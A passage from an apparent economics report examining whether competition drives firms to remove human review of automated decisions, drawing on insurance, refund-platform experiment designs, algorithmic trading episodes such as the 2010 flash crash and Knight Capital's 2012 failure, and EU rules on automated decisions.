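Akgunduz and colleagues also found that the wage rise had a larger effect in less concentrated industries. This suggests that competition strengthens the cost-saving motive, perhaps because a firm with many rivals cannot easily pass higher wages on to its customers. The finding does not show that firms copied each other. Also, robots do not usually replace the kind of decision that a clerk would review.

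Another approach is to measure the technology's appeal in a different country. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used AI adoption among similar American firms to predict adoption at European firms, and found that AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The prediction leaves out purely local rivalry in Europe, so a similar prediction for delegation could be used to estimate how much European firms would delegate without that rivalry. However, if American firms were racing each other, the prediction would include the effects of their race.

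### Changing the number or strength of competitors

Researchers can vary competition directly in a laboratory. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, ran two experiments in which costly research could move a firm's technology up one step. They strengthened competition by reducing the profits of firms at the same technological level. Stronger competition increased research spending by firms that were level with each other but reduced it among firms that had fallen behind, especially when they had little time left to catch up.

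If delegation works the same way, an insurer that is level with its rival may drop human review under pressure, while one that is far behind may keep it. The average effect across all insurers could then be close to zero even if competition strongly affected some of them, so a study should record how far each insurer was from its closest rival at the start.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 European Union countries from 2021 to 2025. AI adoption was lower where regulation limited competition among an industry's important suppliers, such as energy and communications companies. This is only an association, and it concerns competition among suppliers, not among the firms that adopt AI. Expensive energy or poor internet service could explain it without any competitive pressure on the adopters.

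Mergers would provide a closer test. When two national insurers merge, the number of competitors falls in states where both sold policies but not in states where only one did. Researchers could compare how other insurers' review rates changed in the two groups of states. The layoff model predicts a small effect. If insurance workers spend 5% of their income on insurance, going from two insurers to one would lower automation by less than 2 points, and a merger that left several competitors would lower it by less.

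### Organisations with savings to make but few rivals

Public bodies and monopolies help separate cost saving from rivalry because they can save money but have few competitors. Some still remove human review. Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government used automated comparisons with tax records to claim debts from welfare recipients, and removed checks that staff had previously made. The government expected large savings, and the welfare agency had no competitors. Robodebt shows that organisations can remove human review without pressure from rivals, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

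A simple comparison between public bodies and private firms would be misleading, because public bodies might delegate less even if competition had no effect. They often buy software slowly, have stronger legal duties to explain their decisions and cannot keep the money they save.

American insurance for workplace injuries offers a fairer comparison, because public funds in different states handle similar claims but only some have rivals. In Ohio, Washington, North Dakota and Wyoming, a state fund provides this insurance and private insurers cannot sell it. In other states, including New York and California, a state fund competes with private insurers.

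Suppose similar software became available to all of them, and review rates fell from 80% to 40% at the funds with rivals and from 80% to 60% at the monopolies. The 20-point difference between these declines would be an estimate of the total effect of having rivals. It would include the stronger reaction to costs that the Turkish study found in competitive industries and any effect of the number of competitors, neither of which appears in c. With only four monopolies, though, a new director at one of them or a change in the law governing it could distort the result. Researchers would need several years of data from before the software arrived to check that review rates in the two groups had been following similar trends.

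Monopolies could also help measure learning. If a monopoly fund reduced its checks after hearing that insurers elsewhere had done so safely, fear of losing customers could not be the reason.

### Plans to invest are not removal of review

None of the information experiments measured human review. An insurer that plans to spend more on AI might buy software that helps its clerks detect fraud, which could raise its review rate. In the ECB survey, firms that used AI gave their main reasons for doing so. Better core processes accounted for 28% of the answers and lower staff costs for 12%. The survey's list of reasons did not include keeping up with competitors.

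Firms may also not carry out their plans. Menkhoff followed German firms for a year and did find changes in AI adoption. The registration of the Italian trial, *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, includes a plan to ask some of the same firms about their actual adoption 12 months later. Both follow-ups record only whether a firm uses AI, so they cannot detect when an insurer that already uses it dismisses its reviewers.

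### An experiment on human review

An experiment on human review of software decisions needs many firms that make the same kind of decision with the same software. There are too few insurers for this, but thousands of online shops use shared platforms to handle refund requests. Researchers could use a platform's logs to check whether a person opened a request before the software's decision took effect. The main outcome would be the review rate for refunds under $100 six months later. Researchers could also plant errors, such as a valid request that the software had refused, to test whether reviewers were still paying attention.

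All the shops would first receive an audit of how accurately the software had handled their own past requests. They would then know most of what their rivals' choices could teach them about its quality. The researchers would divide the shops into three groups at random:

- **News about rivals:** the shop learns what percentage of its direct competitors let the software decide small refunds without a human check.
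- **News about other shops:** the shop learns the same percentage for shops of similar size and type that sell in another country and do not compete with it.
- **No news:** the shop receives only the audit.

The researchers would have to report true percentages and choose the foreign shops so that both messages contained the same number. Fear of losing customers should affect only the group that receives news about rivals, while learning about the software could affect both groups that receive news. The difference between those two groups would measure competitive pressure if shops found the two messages equally informative about the software. To help check this, the researchers could ask managers before and after the message how reliable they thought the software was.

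Direct competitors should all be in the same group. Otherwise, if an informed shop dropped its checks and cut its prices, an uninformed rival might respond, making the message look less effective than it was. The platform should also check a sample of unreviewed refusals and pay any refunds the software wrongly denied.

The study would need about 610 shops per group to detect a 5-point difference in review rates. This assumes the spread of review rates in McKinsey's 2024 survey, a correlation of 0.7 between a shop's review rates before and after, and a 40% increase in sample size because competing shops resemble each other. But information changes beliefs only modestly, and in the ECB experiment it raised the average forecast for domestic rivals by 4.3 points. If shops matched half of such a change, their review rates would fall by about 2.2 points, and the study would need about 3,300 shops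 per group. Choosing shops whose managers greatly underestimated their rivals' delegation would reduce that number.

| Change in the review rate compared with shops that received no news | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Falls more after news about rivals than after news about other shops | Competitive pressure |
| Falls equally after both kinds of news | Learning from other shops |
| Does not change, although managers now expect more rivals to drop review | No response to rivals |
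| Rises after news about rivals | Shops use human service to attract customers |

Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide how small an effect would count as none. They might set the threshold at a one-point drop in review for every 10-point rise in expected delegation among rivals. If the whole margin of error lay below that threshold, the result would count against the idea that firms cut review because their rivals do, but not against the baseline layoff model, which predicts no such response. A rise in review after news about rivals would be stronger evidence against competitive delegation, because it would mean competition gave these shops a reason to keep people involved.

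## Algorithmic trading as a historical test

Stock markets have already been through most of the process that competitive delegation describes. In the 1990s, people on trading floors still handled most trades. Software now makes nearly all the small decisions within a trade, and nobody checks them one at a time. The change left detailed records of prices, profits and failures, which researchers can compare with the predictions of competitive delegation. But this is only one case, and some of its causes are specific to trading.

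### From the trading floor to software

*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how a pension fund might once have bought 30,000 shares of IBM. The fund could ask a broker to find someone willing to sell the whole amount, or it could hire a floor broker at the New York Stock Exchange, who stood where IBM shares were traded and bought a few at a time to avoid pushing up the price. Each stock had a specialist, a trader responsible for keeping its market running, who published the best available prices and carried out most trades by hand. The specialists' clerks typed all day and barely kept up.

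Today the fund can give the order to an algorithm, which splits it into small orders and chooses the time, price and size of each. Another program picks the exchange. The broker's software checks each order against preset limits, and the exchange's computer matches it with a seller.

Suppose the algorithm splits the purchase into 300 orders of 100 shares. A person decided to buy the 30,000 shares, so the delegation share is zero if we measure that decision. If we count the 300 small orders instead, the delegation share is 100% and the review rate is zero. Nobody used to check the floor broker's 300 choices before they took effect either. Automation mostly replaced the people who made these decisions, whereas the insurer in the earlier examples drops clerks who check the software's decisions.

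### How quickly algorithms spread

Hendershott and colleagues estimate that algorithms' share of American trading volume rose from near zero in about 1998 to a third by 2007. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, cite estimates of 60–80% of share trading, but attribute them to studies published in 2011 and 2014. All of these figures include trades that algorithms executed after a person decided what to buy, so they measure the delegation of execution, not of investment decisions.

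Exchange records did not show which orders came from software, so Hendershott and colleagues used the number of electronic messages to estimate algorithmic trading. For the largest New York stocks, the count rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to about 250 at the end of 2005. The value of shares traded per message fell from about $7,000 to $1,100. The same algorithm can send and cancel more orders without replacing any more people, so the message count probably overstates how far delegation spread.

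Most of the change seems to have happened within existing firms. By 2008 virtually every large broker offered algorithms to its customers, including brokers that had once sent people to the trading floor. Selection, in which adopters outgrow other firms, would have been far too slow. If adopters had outgrown other firms by as much as French robot users did, they would have needed nearly a century to go from 1% of the market to a third.

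The specialists lost their central role over the same decade. The New York Stock Exchange greatly expanded automatic trading in 2006 and 2007, and in 2008 it replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who have fewer privileges and also rely on algorithms.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes trading in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies as almost entirely electronic. Electronic trading is not always automated, since a dealer can accept a price on a screen with a click. Corporate bonds have changed more slowly. A company with one kind of share may have dozens of different bonds, many of which do not trade on a typical day, and dealers still negotiate many large trades by phone or message. This slower change fits the explanation that traders adopted software because it was cheaper and better, since software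 works best where products are uniform and prices are plentiful.

### What automated quotes did in New York

The New York Stock Exchange provides unusually good evidence of the effects of automation itself. Until 2003, specialists were responsible for publishing the best prices for each stock. The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published new prices whenever an order changed them. The exchange started with six large stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and moved the rest to autoquote on 27 May.

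The stocks switched to automated quotes on different dates, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare same-day data from stocks that had switched and stocks that had not. This removed the effect of anything that moved the whole market. Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active stocks.

Trading also became cheaper. The usual measure of cost is the half-spread, half the gap between the best available buying and selling prices. For the largest stocks, the half-spread that traders actually paid fell by 0.17 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%), from a typical level of about 3.7. That would save about $23 on 30,000 shares at $45.90 each. The study found no reliable effect of algorithms in smaller stocks, possibly because most of them switched on the last date, which left little to compare.

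When choosing the early stocks, the exchange favoured large, active ones and those whose specialists liked new technology. The comparison adjusts for fixed differences between stocks, so this selection is a problem only if the early stocks would have improved faster anyway.

These results support the cost-saving motive. Automation improved the service, so even an exchange without competitors would have had a reason to adopt it. The exchange still handled about 80% of trading in its stocks at the time, but rivals also influenced its decision. It wanted to free specialists and clerks to manage a new type of quote for large orders, which it hoped would win back business lost to algorithms and to brokers trading away from the floor. The new quote failed, and the exchange dropped it in 2005 but kept the automation.

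Autoquote also shows how one organisation's automation can encourage another's without any rivalry between them. Faster quotes from the exchange made trading algorithms more useful to its customers. In industry-wide data, the resulting automation could look like firms responding to their competitors.

### A race that only rivals can explain

The competition over speed that followed is much harder to explain by cost saving. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute it to exchanges processing orders continuously and one at a time. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago. For an instant, a fund that tracks the same index is still on sale at the old price. Every trading firm can see this, but only the firm whose order arrives first can buy at that price, even if it is ahead by only a millionth of a second.

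Budish and colleagues valued this opportunity at about $75 million a year. Suppose two equally fast firms split it, earning $37.5 million each, and either can buy a faster cable for $20 million a year. If only one buys the cable, it wins every race and keeps $55 million after paying for it, while the other earns nothing. If both buy it, each keeps $17.5 million. Each firm does better by buying the cable whatever the other does, yet both end up $20 million worse off than if neither had. A single firm with no rival would earn the whole $75 million without buying the faster cable.

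As in the layoff model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. But here a firm without a rival would have no reason to buy, so the whole $40 million can be attributed to competitive pressure, without estimating how much the firms would have spent anyway.

The opportunities in Chicago and New York behaved as this account predicts. According to the Richmond Fed, Budish and colleagues found that as firms became faster, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median opportunity remained just as profitable.

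Measuring such races across a whole market requires records of the losing attempts, which ordinary trading data omit. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or to cancel an order. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* reports a total of 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

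Each of Britain's 100 largest stocks had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average prize was only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money for the winner when measured one second later. But races made up 22% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

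Other investors pay for this through wider spreads, which anyone offering to trade at a fixed price charges to cover the risk that a faster firm will take the offer when it goes out of date. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the cost at about 0.5 basis points of the volume traded outside races. They calculated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in share markets worldwide.

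The $5 billion is the prize firms compete for, and in theory they could spend nearly all of it on speed. The public accounts of five high-speed trading companies suggest that they spend much less. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, found that the companies kept between 27% and 65% of their trading revenue as profit. Costs that did not depend on the number of trades, including technology, made up only 15–30% of total costs. The evidence that firms race is therefore stronger than the evidence that racing uses up most of their earnings.

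### Speed and the absence of human approval

A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in London's trading races. Any firm that asked a person to approve its orders would lose every race. In this part of the market, competition clearly prevents firms from bringing human approval back.

This explanation is less convincing for the 78% of volume that was outside races. Aquilina and colleagues found that 56% was still outside races under a much broader definition, which allowed a race to last up to three milliseconds. A pension fund spreading a purchase over a day could wait a few seconds for a person to approve each small order. It uses software because paying people to do this would cost more and add little.

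The timing also suggests two phases. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when software was replacing people. The race to trade microseconds faster came later, mainly between firms that were already automated. Cost saving therefore better explains the first phase, and competitive pressure the second.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Being a microsecond faster would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete on price. But a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to approve an order, so ending the speed race this way would not restore human review.

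Trading cannot test the prediction that firms with more rivals delegate more, because no comparable market has only one trading firm. It does support the prediction that firms respond to particular rivals, at least for investment in speed.

### Whether the fastest firms keep winning

Baron and colleagues tracked trading in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014 by 16 high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast software to buy and sell many times a day. They measured how quickly each firm could react after another trader accepted one of its offers. The table shows average daily revenue, as estimated by their statistical model, for firms that differ in speed but have similar trading habits.

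| Speed rank in a given month | Daily revenue in Swedish kronor | Compared with slower firms |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest firm | 50,984 | 4.7 times |
| Second to fifth | 26,345 | 2.4 times |
| Sixth or lower | 10,894 | – |

A firm's rank in speed mattered more than its absolute speed, as expected in a race. The fastest firms earned no more per krona traded than slower ones, but they captured many more trades.

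Skill might make firms both faster and better at trading, so Baron and colleagues also examined two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered a faster connection. The three firms that moved up the speed ranking improved their results more than the four that moved down. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because it comes from only seven firms.

Firms with high earnings in one month also tended to have high earnings in the next. The industry's total revenue did not fall over the five years, even though new firms entered, and it remained concentrated in a few firms. In its first month of trading a stock, a newcomer was 1.4 percentage points more likely than an established firm to stop trading it on any given day. That difference compounds to roughly 26% over 21 trading days.

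These figures are only partial evidence for the prediction that firms which do not keep up will close. A firm can give up one stock without closing, and slower firms remained in business. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to 10, but the average for all firms stayed at about 25 milliseconds because many did not try to be the fastest. All 16 firms were automated, so the study does not show how a firm with human traders would have fared.

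The exchanges offer a closer comparison. In a 2010 review, the US securities regulator, the SEC, reported that the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks had fallen from 79% in January 2005 to 25% in October 2009. At the start of that period, the exchange took about 10 seconds on average to fill a small order, and faster electronic competitors took much of its business. This looks like a strong selection effect, but the law had also changed. New federal rules protected a quote from being bypassed for a worse price elsewhere only if traders could reach it automatically. An exchange that relied on people was therefore at a legal as well as a commercial disadvantage.

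### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. It closed down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). (The CFTC is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures.)

The two regulators traced the start of the crash to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the company's trader could have arranged a single large sale, passed the order to a broker or managed it personally. The trader instead used an algorithm that sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

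CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-speed traders and others bought the first contracts. They then began to resell them, often to each other, which raised the volume. If the market traded 40,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm's sales target would be 3,600. If resales doubled the volume to 80,000, the target would rise to 7,200, even if few new buyers had arrived. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this feedback loop as the cause of the sudden fall.

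The algorithm was one of several causes of the fall. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said that there was "no one culprit". Bad news from Europe had already made traders nervous, and firms trading in several markets spread the fall from futures to shares within minutes. The futures price began to recover after the exchange's own software paused trading for five seconds.

A person had approved the original sale, so a review rate calculated from customers' orders would have been 100%. The mistake was that the algorithm's settings didn't include a minimum price, which would have stopped the selling. Someone reviewing the settings beforehand could have noticed this.

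### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of American share trading in 2012. On 1 August a fault in its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It merged with the trading firm GETCO the following year.

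The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 ordinary customer orders. Knight had written new code for a New York exchange programme that opened the same day, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. An instruction meant to start the new code started the old code on that server, and a change made in 2005 had removed the old code's ability to recognise when an order was complete.

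Knight could not have had people review each trade, because looking at 4 million trades for five seconds each within 45 minutes would have required about 7,400 people. It could easily have reviewed the 212 customer orders, but that would not have helped, since there was nothing wrong with them.

People had other chances to intervene. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring program relied entirely on people, did not display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old code too.

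The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by having a second person check the installation. Human review would therefore have been most useful when Knight changed its software, before trading began.

Competition may have contributed, but there is little evidence that it did. The exchange received approval for its programme only four weeks before the programme opened, and Knight wanted its customers to be able to take part. But the SEC found that procedures were missing and did not attribute their absence to haste or to pressure from rivals.

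### Limits, pauses and stop functions

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. A broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

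Knight's chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The chief executive did not notice that this differed from certifying that the controls complied, so the signature, like those of Cigna's doctors, was poor evidence that the signer had checked.

American regulators also changed the rules for pausing trading, known as circuit breakers. In 2010 a market-wide pause required a 10% fall in the Dow, so the flash crash did not trigger one. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has been enough for a 15-minute pause, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Separate limits stop trades in a single stock at prices too far from its recent average. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered market-wide pauses four times in March 2020.

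MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. Together with its technical standards, it requires firms that use trading algorithms to set limits on price, order size and number of messages, and to have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. After a set number of repeated trades, a firm's system must switch off until a designated person restarts it. The rules have also brought back human approval of single trades, but only for exceptions. If a firm wants to send an order that its limits have blocked, its risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

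The table applies these controls to Knight's failure.

| Control | What people decide in advance | How it would have affected Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit on total positions | The largest position the firm may hold | It would probably have stopped the orders almost at once |
| Check for repeated orders | How many trades one order may produce | It would have caught the fault directly |
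| Kill function | Who may use it and when | It would have helped only if staff had used it before looking for the cause |
| Pause in a single stock | How far the price may move | It would have missed many trades, since the SEC counted price moves above 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks |

By a rough calculation, the first control, an automatic stop, would have kept Knight's loss very small. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second.

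### Whether people lost control

People have given up control of individual trades, and no large firm has shown that it can take that control back without trading more slowly. At well-run firms, people still control how much software may buy, at what prices, and when it must stop. These limits are in some respects a stronger control than a floor broker's judgement, because software applies them to every order and does not get tired.

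But a firm's limits protect only against problems that its staff have thought of. Knight had suffered a smaller failure in October 2011, when a system used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Exchanges also need their own pauses, because limits at individual firms may not prevent a crash that many firms cause together, since each firm's orders can look normal.

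The review rate for single trades is close to zero both at a firm with tested limits and at a firm like Knight, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Better measures would be the share of orders subject to an automatic limit, the time needed to stop all trading, and how often people test the limits and the ability to stop trading. Regulators could send a harmless order that exceeds a limit to see whether the system blocks it, much as an insurer can plant a false claim.

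Competition can also weaken automatic checks. Firms typically win races to trade by 5 to 10 microseconds, so a check that takes 10 microseconds could turn a win into a loss. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that matching orders in batches would remove the incentive to make code faster by making it less robust. That incentive is plausible, but neither the flash crash nor Knight's failure is known to have resulted from a firm removing a check to gain speed. Requiring every broker to run similar checks reduces the disadvantage of running them, if firms cannot move to a market with looser rules.

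In these cases, firms restored little oversight on their own. Knight made only narrow fixes to its controls until a disaster, and regulators then pushed the whole industry towards stronger ones. This fits the prediction that reversals are rare while rivals do without review. It also fits the simpler explanation that firms underestimate rare failures even without competition.

### How far trading resembles other decisions

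Trading firms find out quickly whether a decision was good. Aquilina and colleagues could measure the result of a race after one second. Insurers may not learn of a mistake for years, if ever. Trading software can therefore improve faster than claims software, and managers have better grounds for trusting it.

Trading also has a uniform product, since one IBM share is as good as another, and a clear measure of success, since profit captures most of what a trading firm wants. In insurance, two claims for a stolen bicycle may differ in ways that matter to the customers, and low payouts are a success only if the insurer refused the right claims. These differences suggest that other industries will delegate more slowly than trading did.

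Outside trading, limits are a weaker substitute for review. Knight Capital's error increased its positions, so a cap on positions would have caught it. An insurer could cap the total amount its software pays, but this would not help honest customers whose claims the software refused. A limit on refusals might reveal a sudden fault, but not a steady pattern of refusing the wrong people. Somebody would still have to read a sample of files to find those cases.

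The most important difference between trading and ordinary industries is how the market rewards speed. Under the exchanges' rules, a firm that is slightly slower gets nothing. A customer choosing between two insurers will hardly notice whether a claim takes one second or ten, and may prefer the slower company if its decisions are fairer. Insurers could still face strong competitive pressure over prices or delays of several days, but it would leave more room for human review. Speed-race figures should therefore not serve as estimates of competitive pressure in ordinary industries.

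### AI among investors

The newer use of AI to decide what to buy is closer to delegation in other industries. Meng and Chen distinguish it from automated order execution. A fund can use AI to predict returns and still have a person place each trade, or use software to carry out people's decisions. They cite an industry survey in which 91% of asset managers were using AI or planning to. That figure includes firms that had not yet started and, like other adoption figures, does not measure delegation.

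Their model concerns signals, which are patterns that help to predict returns. When many funds use similar AI, they find the same signals and trade on them at the same time, and the profit disappears sooner. The time a signal takes to lose half its value is

h = ln 2/(θ + δ)

θ is the monthly rate at which the signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra rate caused by AI. If θ is 0.012, the signal's half-life without AI is about 58 months. The estimated half-life at current levels of AI use is 18 months, which implies that δ is about 0.027, more than twice θ. If every fund used the same AI, none would gain an advantage from it, much as in the Red Queen version of the layoff model.

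Meng and Chen tested these ideas with simulations matched to features of real data. In the simulations, funds' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. Because this figure comes from a model rather than from actual portfolios, it cannot confirm that AI has had this effect.

Still, the half-life can help test why investors might drop human approval. If a signal loses half its value in 18 months, it loses about 0.13% of its value during a one-day wait for a person to review a trade, which is a small loss if the review catches a serious mistake. If funds trading on such slow signals stop reviewing AI's decisions anyway, a race for speed cannot be the reason, and researchers should look first at the cost of the reviewers.

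## Do oversight rules converge across jurisdictions?

After failures like Knight Capital's, regulators in the United States and Europe tightened their controls on trading software. Competitive delegation predicts that governments will often loosen oversight instead. If an insurer can save money by operating where software is allowed to refuse claims without a human check, a country that requires the check may lose jobs and tax revenue. Its government then has a reason to relax the rule, and other governments have a reason to relax theirs in response. Economists call this a race to the bottom, and it should leave every country's rule close to the least demanding one.

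The race depends on whether firms can escape a rule by moving. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers an online shop based in the EU for all its customers worldwide, and a foreign shop when it sells to people in the EU. A European shop that moved abroad would therefore escape the law only for customers outside the EU. This weakens the race but does not end it, since European firms may still complain that the law handicaps them in foreign markets.

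### Why strict rules might spread instead

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules spread from large markets. The best-known case is California's limits on car emissions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later named the European version the Brussels effect. A company that cannot afford to leave a large market has to meet that market's rules, and may follow them everywhere because one standard is simpler than two. Having paid to comply, it may also want other governments to impose the same rules on its competitors.

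Companies are unlikely to extend human review to markets that don't require it, because its cost rises with every decision. Suppose a company makes a million automated decisions a year, 300,000 of them in a market where a person has to check each one. If a check costs $2, checking the other 700,000 would cost another $1.4 million a year. The company would do so voluntarily only if running two procedures cost more than that. By contrast, a developer who has built a stop button for Europe can include it everywhere at almost no extra cost. Rules about software design should therefore spread more easily than rules that require someone's time.

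Governments may also adopt similar rules independently because they face the same technology. Each might require fewer checks as software becomes more accurate, or more checks after a scandal like Robodebt. Even in an actual race, countries need not react to particular rivals. In the formula of Catalini and colleagues, every country cuts safety to the minimum whatever the others do.

### Turning laws into scores

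To measure convergence, researchers have to make laws comparable, for example by giving each law up to three points on each of four questions.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must review?** | Nobody | Any person | Someone competent, with authority to change the decision | Two such people |
| **When?** | Never | Afterwards, if the affected person asks | Afterwards on request, and the firm needs a listed reason to decide without a person | Before the decision takes effect |
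| **Which decisions?** | None | Those in one industry | A list of high-stakes uses | All with legal or similarly serious effects |
| **What penalty?** | None | A sum too small to matter to a large firm | A substantial fixed sum | A share of the firm's turnover |

The total score ranges from 0 to 12. A law that never requires review should score zero overall, even if its fines are large. Two people should score each law independently, without knowing which result the researchers expect.

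Coders should also record the date legislators passed each law and the date firms have to start obeying it. They should note whether a brief glance by an employee is enough to exempt a decision from the law. If a rule covers only decisions made entirely by software, a firm might avoid it by having someone sign each one, as Cigna's doctors did.

Researchers can start with existing databases. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, tags the EU's AI Act with 32 governance strategies in its entry *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), but the tags show which subjects the law covers, not how strict it is. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in digital regulation, classifies each change by date, policy area and instrument. Its entry *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* is classified as a prohibition because it concerns a ban on AI-generated sexual images.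 The resulting law also postponed human oversight rules, so a researcher who counted only this entry would see regulation tightening and miss the postponement.

In its *Ranking*, the privacy campaign group noyb scored the direction of more than 1,000 proposed amendments to EU privacy law in order to rank members of the European Parliament. The same approach could work for rules on human review, though a test of competition would need coders with no stake in the outcome.

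### What a narrowing spread can show

The table shows invented scores for four jurisdictions at the start of a decade and after three possible histories. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

| Jurisdiction | Start | Lax ones tighten | Strict ones loosen | All loosen equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
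| D | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| **Average** | **6.0** | **8.5** | **3.5** | **4.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **3.2** | **1.1** | **1.1** | **3.2** |

The spread narrows by the same amount whether the lax jurisdictions tighten their rules or the strict ones loosen theirs, so researchers also have to check which ones changed. When the lax ones tighten, D stays at 10 and A rises from 2 to 7, which fits the Brussels effect if D is also the largest market. When the strict ones loosen, A stays at 2 and D falls from 10 to 5, as in a race to the bottom.

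If all four jurisdictions loosen their oversight rules by two points, the spread between them does not change. Testing only for convergence would therefore miss a general move away from human review. Either cheaper and better software or the early stage of a race could cause such a move.

The strict jurisdictions B, C and D might each have relaxed their rules towards A's because their own courts were overloaded with complaints, so even this shift doesn't prove that they were competing. Evidence of competition would have to show that each one relaxed its rules after the jurisdictions it competes with did, and relaxed them more where it had more business to lose.

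### The EU's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and contest the decision.

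An insurer that met these conditions could have a review rate of zero, since a person would look at a decision only afterwards, if the customer asked. Article 22 mainly limits when a firm may make decisions without human involvement and gives customers a way to request it.

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed rewriting the article. The new version would have replaced the right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let companies rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even where a person could have made the same decision.

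The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted part of this. In March 2026 the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early draft that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure, in EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, pointed out that the clarification about contracts survived only in a recital, a passage that guides interpretation but does not bind. (Barczentewicz's policy group had argued for looser rules.)

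The governments agreed their common position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position may differ from the May draft on this point. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it and that the European Parliament was due to settle its own position in February. The governments and Parliament can begin negotiating only after that, so the original Article 22 was still the law in late 2026.

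Some evidence suggests that competition between economies motivated the reform. The May draft's opening paragraph refers to "the competitiveness challenge of the Union". In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying the measures would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness. But both statements concern a large package that also covers cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks. On automated decisions, the governments kept more of the existing rule than the Commission had proposed, which is hard to explain if they were competing to loosen it.

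The scoring scheme above would miss this dispute. Every version requires a company to have a listed reason for leaving people out, so the score for timing stays at 2. A finer scale could separate the versions, but coders would have to make more judgements on which they might disagree.

### The AI Act's postponed oversight duties

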